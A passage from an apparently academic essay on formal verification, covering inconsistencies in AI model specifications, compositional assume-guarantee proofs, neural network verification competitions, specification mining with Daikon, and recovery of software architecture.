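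Without rubrics, judges often disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set one value against another. They had three AI judges compare answers from OpenAI's models with the Model Spec. Agreement among the judges, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One request was for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because it considered leaving out established science inaccurate.

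Sometimes models score badly because a specification is poorly worded. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined why most models did badly on OpenAI's clause about preventing imminent harm. The clause called for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. The clause was incomplete in the sense used by *Verus-SpecGym*, because good answers failed it.

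Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) carried out the most direct search for contradictions in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They split the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a precondition and a postcondition in plain English. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if some situation satisfies both preconditions but no behaviour can satisfy both postconditions, even after allowing for exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. They kept the rules in English because they thought a formal language would lose distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must".

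An AI model proposed 13 inconsistencies, and two human reviewers upheld five. In one, a user asks a model to add explanatory comments to some code and return only the code, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another says code should typically run. In a second, local law requires the model to omit something and forbids mentioning the omission, but a rule requires the model to disclose it. No program can meet a specification that contradicts itself in a situation that actually arises, so compliance can't be proved there.

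Some of the five are less convincing than others. For example, one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, but a model can follow both by not reassuring the user. The search also found few problems among more than 80,000 pairs of rules, though it may have missed some.

It isn't clear how many obligations the Model Spec contains. Ahmed and colleagues used 46 statements, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used 197 tenets, Guo and Wolfe used 225 focus areas, and Xie and colleagues used 405 rules. Some of the difference comes from revisions to the document, but much of it probably comes from how people divide its paragraphs.

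None of this refutes premise 3, because it is about the inside of the network. The laboratories' standards need interpretation before anyone can apply them, and none of them specifies what any part of the network must do.

### Cheaper proofs

AI systems have recently become much better at writing code and proving it correct. *AuXSpec* (2026) concludes that this makes specifications a more important bottleneck, because writing one in a proof assistant still takes considerable expertise. AI could write the specifications too, but Zheng and colleagues would treat them as hypotheses until somebody has checked them independently. Another risk is that a specification written with the code in view may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) investigates this problem.

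Amster and colleagues show why the proof itself can't catch such errors. They took 182 examples in the verification language Dafny in which the English requirement and the formal contract disagree, and the verifier accepted every one. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The contract said

a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..]

The slice on the left stops just before the last element, so the result c keeps the front element and loses the last one. A program that does this passes verification.

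Their tool, claimcheck, has one AI model translate the contract into English without access to the requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. For the array, the first model wrote that c contains all elements except the last, and the second flagged the mismatch. The tool still missed about 5% of the mismatches in Dafny and 12% of those in Lean, another proof language. Most of these were simple planted errors, such as a negated statement or an altered constant, so the tool may well miss subtler misunderstandings more often. With the strongest judge they tried, the extra translation step gave almost no benefit over a single well-informed prompt.

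Machine-written proofs also give some reason to doubt premise 2. An AI can propose the loop invariants and the specifications of internal parts, and people don't have to write or even read them, because the checker rejects a proof that relies on a false one. However, a proof can succeed even if the outermost specification is wrong, so someone who knows what the program is for has to read that specification. A sorting program's specification has two conditions, but there is not yet a formal specification for a chatbot that should give honest advice.

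## Proving a system part by part

A model checker verifies a system by exploring every state the system can reach and looking for one that violates the specification. This works for small systems, but the number of states multiplies with each added component, a problem called state explosion. Ten components with 1,000 states each have up to 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ joint states, because any state of one may occur together with any state of the others. Visiting them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10¹³ years. Many joint states may be unreachable, and good tools describe whole sets of states with formulas instead of listing them, but large systems are often still too big to check. Counted separately, the ten components have only 10,000 states in total, so checking them one at a time would be easy if each one's correctness didn't depend on what the others do.

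### Calls and memory

In an ordinary program the parts are usually procedures. Suppose the summing loop becomes the body of a procedure total(a, n). The proof about the loop then gives this triple:

{n ≥ 0} s := total(a, n) {s = a[0] + … + a[n−1]}

Under the procedure-call rule, a proof about any code that calls total may use this triple and nothing else about total. The caller has to show that the precondition holds at the call, and can then rely on the postcondition. Here is a caller that computes an average:

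```
mean(a, n):
    s := total(a, n)
    return s / n
```

Suppose the precondition of mean is n ≥ 1. This implies n ≥ 0, so the call to total is legitimate, and the result is the sum divided by a nonzero number. If a programmer later rewrites total to add the numbers from the other end, only the triple for total needs a new proof. The proofs about mean and any other callers remain valid.

But the triple describes only the value of s, not the rest of memory, so it would still be true if total also erased the caller's list of customers. Adding "and nothing else changes" to the postcondition would mean listing everything else in the program.

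Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, handles this with a notion of ownership. The formula x ↦ 3 describes a single memory cell, at address x, that contains 3. P ∗ R means that memory splits into two areas that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. A triple {P} C {Q} counts as true only if the code C stays within the memory that P describes, apart from any new memory it allocates. This gives the frame rule:

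if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

as long as C doesn't assign to a variable that R mentions. For example, storing 4 at address x turns x ↦ 3 into x ↦ 4. By the frame rule, it also turns x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3 into x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3. If an ordinary "and" joined the two formulas, x and y might be two names for the same cell, and the instruction would change both. The ∗ rules this out. A proof about C can therefore ignore all the memory that C doesn't own, which is much of what encapsulation is good for.

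### Assumptions and guarantees

Components that run at the same time can affect each other at any moment, so a component's specification has to include what it expects of its surroundings. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The basic assume-guarantee rule is:

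if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together, and "true" means no assumption. If M₁ ensures P as long as A holds, and M₂ ensures A under no assumption, then together they ensure P.

Let M₁ be a server with a slot for one request, and let M₂ be its only client. Let P be the property that no request arrives while the slot is full. The server can't ensure P alone, because a client might send two requests in a row. So let A be the assumption that the client never sends a request before receiving the reply to its previous one.

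- Server: it always empties the slot before it replies. Under A, a new request means that the client has already received the last reply, so the slot is empty.
- Client: it runs a loop that sends a request, waits for the reply and starts again. This satisfies A even if the server never replies.

By the rule, P holds for the client and server together, provided the network doesn't duplicate or invent messages. If each has 1,000 states, they have up to a million joint states. But A only has to track whether the client is waiting for a reply, so a model checker can examine each component together with A in a few thousand states. The split also helps to locate mistakes. A server that replied before emptying the slot would fail its half of the proof, because a quick client could send the next request before the slot was empty.

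### Circular arguments

In this example, the server relies on the client, which relies on no other component. Real components often rely on each other, and *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* notes that the basic rule doesn't support circular reasoning. Such reasoning can lead to false conclusions. Suppose x and y both start at 0. One component waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, and the other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. The first component guarantees that if y eventually becomes 1, so does x, and the second guarantees the reverse. Careless circular reasoning would lead us to conclude that both variables eventually become 1, but both components wait forever.

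Now suppose that x and y both start at 0, and that at every tick of a clock one component copies the previous value of y into x while the other copies the previous value of x into y. If y is always 0 then x is always 0, and vice versa. This time the circular conclusion, that both are always 0, is correct. If either variable changed from 0, there would be a first tick at which it did, but its new value would be copied from the tick before, when both were still 0. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport use a similar pair of examples in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995).

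The second argument is sound by induction over time. The property forbids something from ever happening rather than requiring that something eventually happen, it holds at the start, and each component maintains its guarantee for one more tick as long as the other has maintained its own so far. Without the delay, the argument would fail, because two wires that each have to equal the other at the same instant could both be at 1.

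Proofs about recursive procedures use the same idea. The proof of a procedure's body may assume that its recursive calls meet the specification, because any run that finishes must reach a call that makes no further recursive calls.

### When splitting saves little

Splitting a system doesn't always make verification much easier, which makes premise 1 harder to accept. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tested this in *Breaking up is hard to do*, using two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, on a set of systems and properties. They tried every way of dividing each system into two, generated the assumptions automatically, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. The divided approach could handle larger systems than the same tool could check whole in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The researchers called the results discouraging.

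A likely reason is that a generated assumption can be very large, in the worst case exponentially larger than the component it describes. The assumption about the client was tiny because the client follows a simple protocol that somebody chose. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) had already reported in *You assume, we guarantee* that assume-guarantee reasoning does not instantly solve large problems, and that its success depends critically on constructing suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified stand-ins for the real components.

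So the experiment suggests that not every division works, which somewhat supports premise 2. It is weaker evidence against premise 1, because even if division rarely lets a tool verify larger programs, the tool may still be unable to verify a large program whole.

### Networks verified as one block

Tools that verify neural networks are a more serious challenge to premise 1, because they generally treat a network as one function with no internal interfaces. For example, a network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and return h₁ + h₂. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The simplest method uses the range of the input to calculate a range for each layer in turn. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that the output lies between 0 and 2. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, then h₂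 is 0 and the output is x. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases.

Better tools use linear bounds instead of plain ranges, so they need fewer splits. In the worst case, however, n neurons that can each be active or inactive produce 2ⁿ cases, which is another form of state explosion. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

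The range of one layer's output serves as the assumption for the next layer, so the ranges could be called interfaces. But the tool calculates them afresh from the weights for each set of inputs, and nobody has to know what the numbers mean. The ranges are often too loose to complete the proof, so the tool has to split.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between these tools. It had 13 tools, 30 sets of benchmarks and 553 networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous year's contest had 8 teams and 25 sets of benchmarks. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting. The runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers created in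 two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | Label stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | Label stays the same under small changes to the picture |
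| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | Label stays the same under changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

The tools didn't necessarily solve the problems for every network in the contest, and changing one pixel of one picture covers a very small share of the possible inputs. The vision transformers are also much simpler than usual, with only two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify.

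Verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to be provably robust. For one benchmark, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 proofs about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per proof. It ran out of time on 2,994 proofs (about 5%), including 14% of those for one classifier.

Some of the contest's benchmarks were made from systems with several parts. One came from a database index built as a tree of small networks, where the first network's prediction selects the next network to run. This selection step was inconvenient or impossible for the tools to handle, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the tree. Another benchmark merges a controller, the dynamics of the system it controls and a safety certificate into what a tool can treat as a single network. The contest's new specification language allows several networks in one problem, so designers may have less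 reason to combine parts in future.

Premise 1 is too strong. People can prove some things about large networks without dividing them into parts, and automatic analysers can do the same for weak properties of ordinary programs, such as memory safety. The premise is more plausible if it covers only rich specifications, such as the full functional correctness of a compiler, which is a much stronger property than robustness around a single picture.

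### Assumptions that machines find

Premise 2 has its own difficulty, because a machine can sometimes write the assumptions. Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu published a method for this in 2003, and Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, describe the fully automated framework that grew out of this work. It uses L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns a finite-state machine by asking questions about it. A model checker answers the questions. For the client and server, a run might go like this:

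1. L* proposes that the client may send anything at any time. The checker finds that the server then fails on "request, request", so L* excludes that sequence.
2. L* proposes that the client may send only one request ever. The server now passes, but the checker finds that the real client breaks this assumption with "request, reply, request".
3. The checker tries that sequence on the server. If the server had failed, this would have been a genuine bug in the combined system. The server copes, so the assumption was too strict, and L* relaxes it.
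4. L* proposes that requests and replies alternate. Both components pass, and the proof is complete.

The final proposal is the assumption a person would have written. In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou instead get assumptions by simplifying one of the components and restoring detail where the simplification is too crude.

A tool can also work backwards from the specification of the whole system. In this approach, a contract states what a component assumes and what it guarantees. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives a procedure that computes the contract for a missing component from the contracts for the whole system and all the other components. In the paper's emergency-braking example, the car has to be slow enough to stay at least a metre from an obstacle over the next second,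 and it follows speed commands to within 0.5 metres per second. If the obstacle is 5 metres away, the speed must be at most 4 metres per second, so it is enough for the missing controller to command at most 3.5.

All of these methods require someone to divide the system into parts first. L* learned that requests and replies must alternate, but someone had to specify that a client and a server exchange them. Researchers have tried to automate this division, with limited success. L* also needs a finite list of possible events, and the layers of a neural network pass each other vectors of real numbers, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

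Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate a different part of the work, the search for invariants. They verify protocols by finding an inductive invariant, which does for a protocol what a loop invariant does for a loop. They divide the system into components so that each local invariant only has to remain true through the steps of its own component, rather than through every step in the system. They drew the boundaries and wrote the assumptions that connect the components by hand, then used a tool called Endive to search for the local invariants.

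The results are mixed. For example, Two Phase Commit is a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Endive needed 34.8 seconds for the whole protocol and 30.4 seconds for the slowest of its three components. Running the three searches in parallel therefore saved a little time, but running them in sequence would have taken longer than searching the whole protocol at once.

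The other case was a protocol from the database company MongoDB that keeps copies of data consistent across servers. Endive failed on the whole protocol and on two of its three components, so Dardik and Kang had to write those invariants themselves. Dividing the protocol still made the proof much shorter. The three local proofs took 372 steps in total (61, 123 and 188), while a proof for the whole protocol took 1,686. One of the handwritten assumptions was that each term has at most one leader, which was already a central fact in the standard argument for protocols of this kind. Much of the reduction may have come from knowing which fact to assume at the boundary between components.

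Premise 2 therefore seems too broad where it concerns internal specifications. A machine can sometimes supply the intermediate assumption when it is given a boundary and an overall property. But in these examples, people still chose the boundary and decided what the whole system must do.

### Contracts around a neural component

Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers who build a vehicle with a neural network in it should draw a boundary around the network instead of trying to make it the trusted core of the system. One arrangement they recommend is the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally drives and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when it detects danger.

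*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and stated assumptions about separate components. In the main case study, a car must brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow, but the camera system comes with no guarantee.

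If two of the three readings are within a distance e of the truth, the median is too, however wrong the third may be, because the median either equals one of those two readings or lies between them. Vin and colleagues proved the required property of the median filter in Lean. Together with the manufacturers' guarantees, this proof covers the 35% of driving situations in which both guarantees apply, so the tool could run all its simulations on the other 65%.

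The tool combines the components by adding their maximum failure rates. If perception fails in at most 4% of cases and the brakes in at most 1%, both work in at least 95%. After 8 hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. Testing the components separately exceeded that bound after 15 minutes.

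In a second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. The guarantees covered 53% of situations, and the gain was smaller, from 99.61% to 99.81%. Vin and colleagues had spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand, but Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checked both sets, so nobody had to trust the AI's work.

The braking result is a useful demonstration of the method, but the guarantee is too weak to rely on in traffic. It allows for failure in up to 5.4% of simulated cases, and it depends on the simulator and on the engineers' assumptions about the sensors and brakes. The simulated camera also returned the true distance plus a little random noise, rather than the output of a neural network. Where the manufacturers' guarantees apply, the proof would still work if the camera always returned zero.

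The proof about the car in a crosswind required more of its network, because the controller had to meet a condition on its output. But that contract also covered only the network's inputs and outputs, and did not divide the network into parts that could be verified separately. This works well when most of what matters is outside the network, as in a car with a median filter and ordinary brakes. In a chatbot, the network does nearly all the work, so a contract on its inputs and outputs specifies almost the whole system and leaves nearly all of the proof still to do.

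## Inferring specifications from a running program

Someone who inherits a program without specifications can run it and look for regularities. If a variable is never negative in a thousand runs, the programmer may have intended that. Tools have automated such guesses since the late 1990s. These tools are an obvious challenge to premise 2, which holds that people did not find their specifications in finished code.

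### Daikon

The best-known of these tools is Daikon, which Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) describe in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. It works in four steps:

1. Extra code records the values of the variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each procedure and the top of each loop.
2. Daikon fills in a fixed list of templates with these variables. The templates include "x is constant", "x lies between c and d", "x leaves remainder c when divided by d", "x < y" and "y = cx + d". Daikon also treats some derived quantities as variables, such as the length and the sum of an array.
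3. It checks each formula against the recorded values and drops the formula at the first counterexample.
4. It reports the survivors that are unlikely to be coincidences.

This is easy to do by hand for the procedure total(a, n), which adds up the n numbers in a and returns the sum s. Here are three runs:

| a | n | s at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3, 6, 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 0, 7, 1, 1 | 4 | 9 |

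The second run rules out "s is constant". The first two runs fit s = 6n − 7, but the third does not, because the formula gives 17. Formulas that fit all three runs include "s = sum(a)" and "s is odd". The formula "s = sum(a)" is true of every run in which n is the length of a, while "s is odd" just happens to hold for these inputs and would be refuted by the array 2, 2.

The last step of the method is meant to catch such accidents. Daikon estimates how likely a formula would be to hold if the values were random, and in the 2001 experiments it reported only formulas with a probability below 0.01. Three random whole numbers are all odd one time in eight, so Daikon would reject the claim about odd sums. A random number between 1 and 20 would match the sum three times in a row only once in 8,000 attempts, so that formula would pass. The test helps when there are too few runs, but not when they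 are badly chosen. If a tester happened to pick seven arrays with odd sums, the probability would fall to 1/128, and Daikon would report the claim about odd sums.

Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a textbook program that sums an array, using 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 numbers each. Daikon recovered the textbook's precondition, postcondition and loop invariant. It also reported that n is the length of the array, which the program needs but the textbook's formal specification had left out. Finally, it reported that n lies between 7 and 13, which was true only of the test data and disappeared when they drew the arrays from a different distribution.

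Daikon can find only properties that fit its templates. The 2001 version had no template for a linear relation among four variables, or for the rules that keep certain search trees balanced. Ernst and colleagues left such formulas out to limit the running time, though users could add their own.

### Rules about the order of calls

Many rules that programmers must follow concern the order of events, such as the rule that a program must close every connection it opens. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) infer such rules in the form of automata. Each automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, and each arrow is labelled with a procedure call. The automaton allows a sequence of calls if following the arrows with those labels, in order, leads from the start state to an end state.

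Their example is a server that opens a socket (one end of a network connection), prepares it, accepts clients, exchanges data with each and finally closes the socket. A bug makes one rarely used branch return without closing the socket. Most runs never reach that branch, so they show the correct order. A verifier that compared every path through the code with an automaton learned from those runs could find the bug.

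To get the automaton, the tool records each call with its arguments and results. It groups calls that depend on one another, such as the call that creates socket 7 and the later calls that use it, and replaces the 7 with a name like x so that runs with different socket numbers look alike. A learning algorithm builds an automaton from these groups and counts how often the groups follow each arrow. The tool removes the rarely used arrows, and an expert inspects the remaining automaton.

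The frequencies are necessary because examples of correct behaviour don't determine a rule. Suppose the runs contain one, two or three reads before the socket closes. The rule might be "any number of reads" or "at most three", and no finite list of correct runs can exclude a limit equal to the largest number of reads seen. Frequencies also let the tool discard a few buggy runs as noise.

Ammons and colleagues tested the method on programs for X11, a window system. According to an English manual, a program claiming the clipboard (strictly, the "selection") must pass along the time of the event that prompted the claim. The tool did not discover this rule from the whole collection of programs, because several of them broke it. So Ammons and colleagues started again with one program and added 15 others one at a time. An expert examined every run that the current automaton rejected. It rejected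 11. In six cases the automaton was too narrow, in two the program had a bug, and in three the program was legitimately using the mechanism for something other than cut-and-paste. The final automaton had six states and nine arrows and matched the manual closely. But the expert had to use knowledge of the rule's purpose to distinguish bugs from legitimate exceptions, because the recorded calls did not show the difference.

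### Guessing and checking

Recorded runs can show only that a formula has held so far. A prover can settle whether it always holds, and then it no longer matters where the formula came from. The guesser can be a person, Daikon or a language model. (The L* algorithm and its model checker divided the work in the same way when they learned the assumption about the client.)

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of proving that a variable x is not 700 when a loop ends. The guess that x > 0 is true but does not rule out 700. The guess that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 is also true, and it is sufficient because 7 divides 700 exactly. The system proves the claim by using a conventional verifier to check that the guess always holds at the top of the loop and that the claim follows from it.

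Language models often propose invariants that are nearly right but miss a detail. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a loop makes m passes, and each pass adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The claim to prove is that a ends between −m and m. With j counting the passes from 1, GPT-4o correctly proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but it omitted the condition that j is at most m + 1. The prover could therefore establish only that j > m at the end, which puts no limit on a. When told that its invariants were insufficient, the model proposed the final claim as an invariant, which fails because one more pass could take a from m to m + 1.

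Li and colleagues instead have the model write out its argument, translate the steps into logical implications and check each one with a solver. In one case, the solver found that j > m does not imply j = m + 1, and the model, given this result, added the missing bound. With GPT-4.1, already an old model by then, the method solved 445 of 460 C programs and 47 of 50 with non-linear properties. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that reasoning models combined with a solver solved every program in Code2Inv, a standard benchmark on which an earlier system had solved 107 of 133.

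Results on longer programs are less impressive. Wei and colleagues used 866 programs from a verification competition, with an average length of 52 lines. For 710 of them, GPT-5.2 proposed an invariant that the verifier could confirm. But the verifier can also search for invariants without the model. With a 60-second limit, the model's guesses let it solve 21 programs that it couldn't solve alone. With a 500-second limit, that number fell to one. Of 50 sampled guesses that timed out, 19 only repeated the claim to be proved. The model was more useful on a separate set of hard programs that the verifier couldn't solve alone in ten minutes. With the model's help, the verifier solved 24 of them.

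These results are more evidence against premise 2 as it applies to loop invariants, at least in short programs. However, the task in every experiment included the final claim.

### What a program does and what it should do

Suppose a programmer starts the loop in total at i = 1 by mistake, so that it skips the first number. Given enough runs, Daikon could report

s = sum(a) − a[0]

which fits one of its templates. No run contradicts this formula, and a prover can confirm it for every non-empty array. It is a true statement about the program, and the program is wrong.

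A mined specification describes what the code does, including its bugs, whereas the specifications discussed so far are normative and define what the code should do. The difference matters less inside a proof, where a mined formula can serve as a lemma once somebody has proved it, but the formula can't serve as the standard for the whole program.

A descriptive formula can still help reveal a bug if a person compares it with what they expected. Ernst and colleagues gave Daikon's output to two programmers who had to add a feature to an uncommented C program of 563 lines. The programmers expected one index always to be smaller than another when a certain procedure began, so when Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal, they looked up the runs in which the two were equal. They found an index of 101 or more into an array of 100 elements, an error that a suite of 5,542 tests had apparently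 not exposed.

A programmer about to change old code needs a description of what it currently does, and Ernst (2007) argues that inferred properties are preferable to a human-written specification for certain tasks.

A good reply to this distinction is that behaviour common to many programs is evidence of what their programmers intended. Ammons and colleagues wrote that "common behavior is often correct behavior". If 99 programs close their sockets and one doesn't, that one is probably wrong, and we can see this without a manual. Later tools relied on this idea at a larger scale. *Perracotta* (Yang, Evans and colleagues) mined call-order rules from imperfect traces, and *NEGWeb* (Thummalapenta and Xie, 2007) extended the search to billions of lines of open-source code to find places where a programmer had forgotten a check.

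I think this reply is right about shared libraries. Many people wrote the programs, most of them knew roughly how the library was supposed to work, and their mistakes were at least partly independent. Agreement among the programs is weaker evidence when a mistake is common, as it was among the X11 programs. It is also evidence only of how to use the library, not of what each program is for, so it doesn't help with a program that is the only one of its kind. One could compare many neural networks trained for the same task, but networks trained on the same data would probably share many of their mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of what anybody wanted.

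### Activation patterns in networks

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks. They call a neuron "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" otherwise, and look for patterns of on and off neurons that go with a particular output. Let F be the network, let F_l(x) be the activations at layer l for the input x, and let σ be a pattern. The inferred rule is

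for every x: if σ(F_l(x)), then P(F(x))

where P is a property of the output, such as "the label is 5". The pattern is a precondition that somebody found by running the network.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) proposed using such patterns as specifications because local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one picture at a time. In their experiments, the regions that tools could verify were too small to include pictures from the test set. A pattern can cover pictures that are far apart if they have similar effects inside the network. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for minimal patterns, because a pattern that constrains fewer neurons covers more inputs.

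A recent version of this work is the tool that Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present in *Prophecy*. It records activations for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output property from them. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions on neurons, which can now use any threshold instead of just zero. A solver then tries to prove the rule. The published examples come from a small network that reads handwritten digits and from CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with captions:

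| Rule predicts | Relevant test images that match the rule | Matching test images for which it is right | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5, correctly read | 78% | 100% | Yes, within a limited region |
| Digit 2, correctly read | 18% | 95% | Against six of the nine other digits |
| CLIP labels the picture correctly | 69% | 67% | Not attempted |
| CLIP labels the picture wrongly | 8% | 36% | Not attempted |

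The best-looking rule, for the digit 5, concerns a layer with only ten neurons, which appear to be the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other digits to be at most 1,778.3, so its premise already implies that 5 beats those eight. The rule for the digit 2 concerns an earlier layer of 32 neurons, where there is more to discover, but it covers far fewer images.

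These percentages are also shares of test images, not of all possible inputs, and the proofs cover a different region. For the digit 5, the solver checked only inputs in which every pixel lies between the lowest and highest values found at that position in the matching training images, with similar limits on the neurons. An ordinary 5 with one unusual pixel may fall outside this region. If a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and tries again, down to a single training image if necessary. Some proof therefore always succeeds, but it may cover almost no inputs. Gopinath and colleagues don't report what share of the input space the proved regions cover.

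The rules for CLIP resemble the claim about odd sums. The tool could choose among 263,168 activations and had about 350 training images, so it was likely to find conditions that fitted those images by chance. Both rules were right every time in training. The published percentages imply that CLIP labelled 100 of the 149 test images (67%) correctly. The rule for correct labels was also right 67% of the time, so it did no better than picking images at random.

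Even a proved pattern with wide coverage would describe what the network does rather than what it should do. If a picture of a 3 produces the pattern for 5, the network labels it 5. This satisfies the proved rule, but the label is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues list "lack of intent" among the reasons networks raise safety concerns, and they cautiously call their rules "likely specifications".

The patterns are more useful as lemmas. To prove that every input satisfying A leads to an output satisfying B, one can look for a pattern σ at a middle layer, prove that A implies σ using only the layers before it, and prove that σ implies B using only the layers after it. Gopinath and colleagues describe this use for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The pattern σ serves the same purpose as the intermediate statement between two pieces of code, although nobody wrote it and nobody has to know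 what it means. This is a counterexample to premise 4 if the premise covers every proof about every network, though so far only for networks with a few hundred neurons. People who knew what the system was for still supplied condition B.

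## Recovering the architecture of undocumented code

Daikon records variables where procedures start and end, so it depends on a programmer having already divided the code into procedures. A large old program may have thousands of procedures spread over hundreds of files, and its design documents are often out of date or missing. An engineer who wants to change the program has to work out which files belong together. Software engineers call this architecture recovery. The result is usually a division of the source files into groups. These groups may not be modules in Parnas's sense, since a group need not hide a design decision.

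### Guessing a structure and checking it

One way to begin is with a guess. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, describe a method with four steps:

1. The engineer draws boxes for the parts the program probably has, and arrows for the calls that probably run between them.
2. A tool extracts the actual calls from the code.
3. The engineer writes a map that assigns files or folders to boxes.
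4. Another tool uses the map to turn the actual calls into arrows between boxes, and compares these with the drawing.

If H is the set of arrows the engineer drew and M is the set that comes from the code, the tool reports three sets:

- convergences, H ∩ M, which are in both
- divergences, M \ H, which are only in the code
- absences, H \ M, which are only in the drawing

A developer who knew other Unix systems tried this on NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of C. He was interested in its virtual memory, which moves data between memory and disk. His map had only seven lines. One assigned every file with "pager" in its name to Pager, the box for the code that moves this data.

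He had expected the pager to call the file system. The tool found no such calls, but found calls from the file system to the pager. He looked at these and concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager, which is useful to know before changing either one. The session took an hour, not counting the extraction of the calls.

The absence may not have been real, though, because the map may have been incomplete. Unix kernels often call file system code through function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a function, and a tool that looks for functions by name can miss these calls.

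Murphy and colleagues report several other uses. A Microsoft engineer spent four weeks applying the method to Excel before a reorganisation, and produced a map of almost 1,000 lines for over a million lines of code. A compiler that students found hard to change had unexpected dependencies between almost every pair of boxes. A subsystem of 6,000 lines matched its design documents exactly. The aim in each case was a picture good enough for the task. The tools compare arrows without using any description of what the parts are supposed to do.

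### Grouping files automatically

Clustering tools do without the engineer's guess. Bunch, for example, gives every possible grouping a score and searches for a grouping with a high one. In a version of the score called TurboMQ, a group with μ dependencies inside it and c dependencies crossing its boundary, in either direction, contributes

μ / (μ + c/2)

and the score is the sum over all groups. Suppose a small program reads orders and prints invoices. It has six files and seven dependencies:

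- read uses check and store
- check uses store
- print uses price, tax and store
- price uses tax

Here are the scores of four groupings:

| Grouping | Calculation | TurboMQ |
|---|---|---|
| {read, check, store}, {print, price, tax} | 3/3.5 + 3/3.5 | 1.71 |
| {read, check}, {store, print}, {price, tax} | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 | 1.33 |
| {read, check}, {store, print, price, tax} | 1/2 + 4/5 | 1.30 |
| all six files together | 7/7 | 1.00 |

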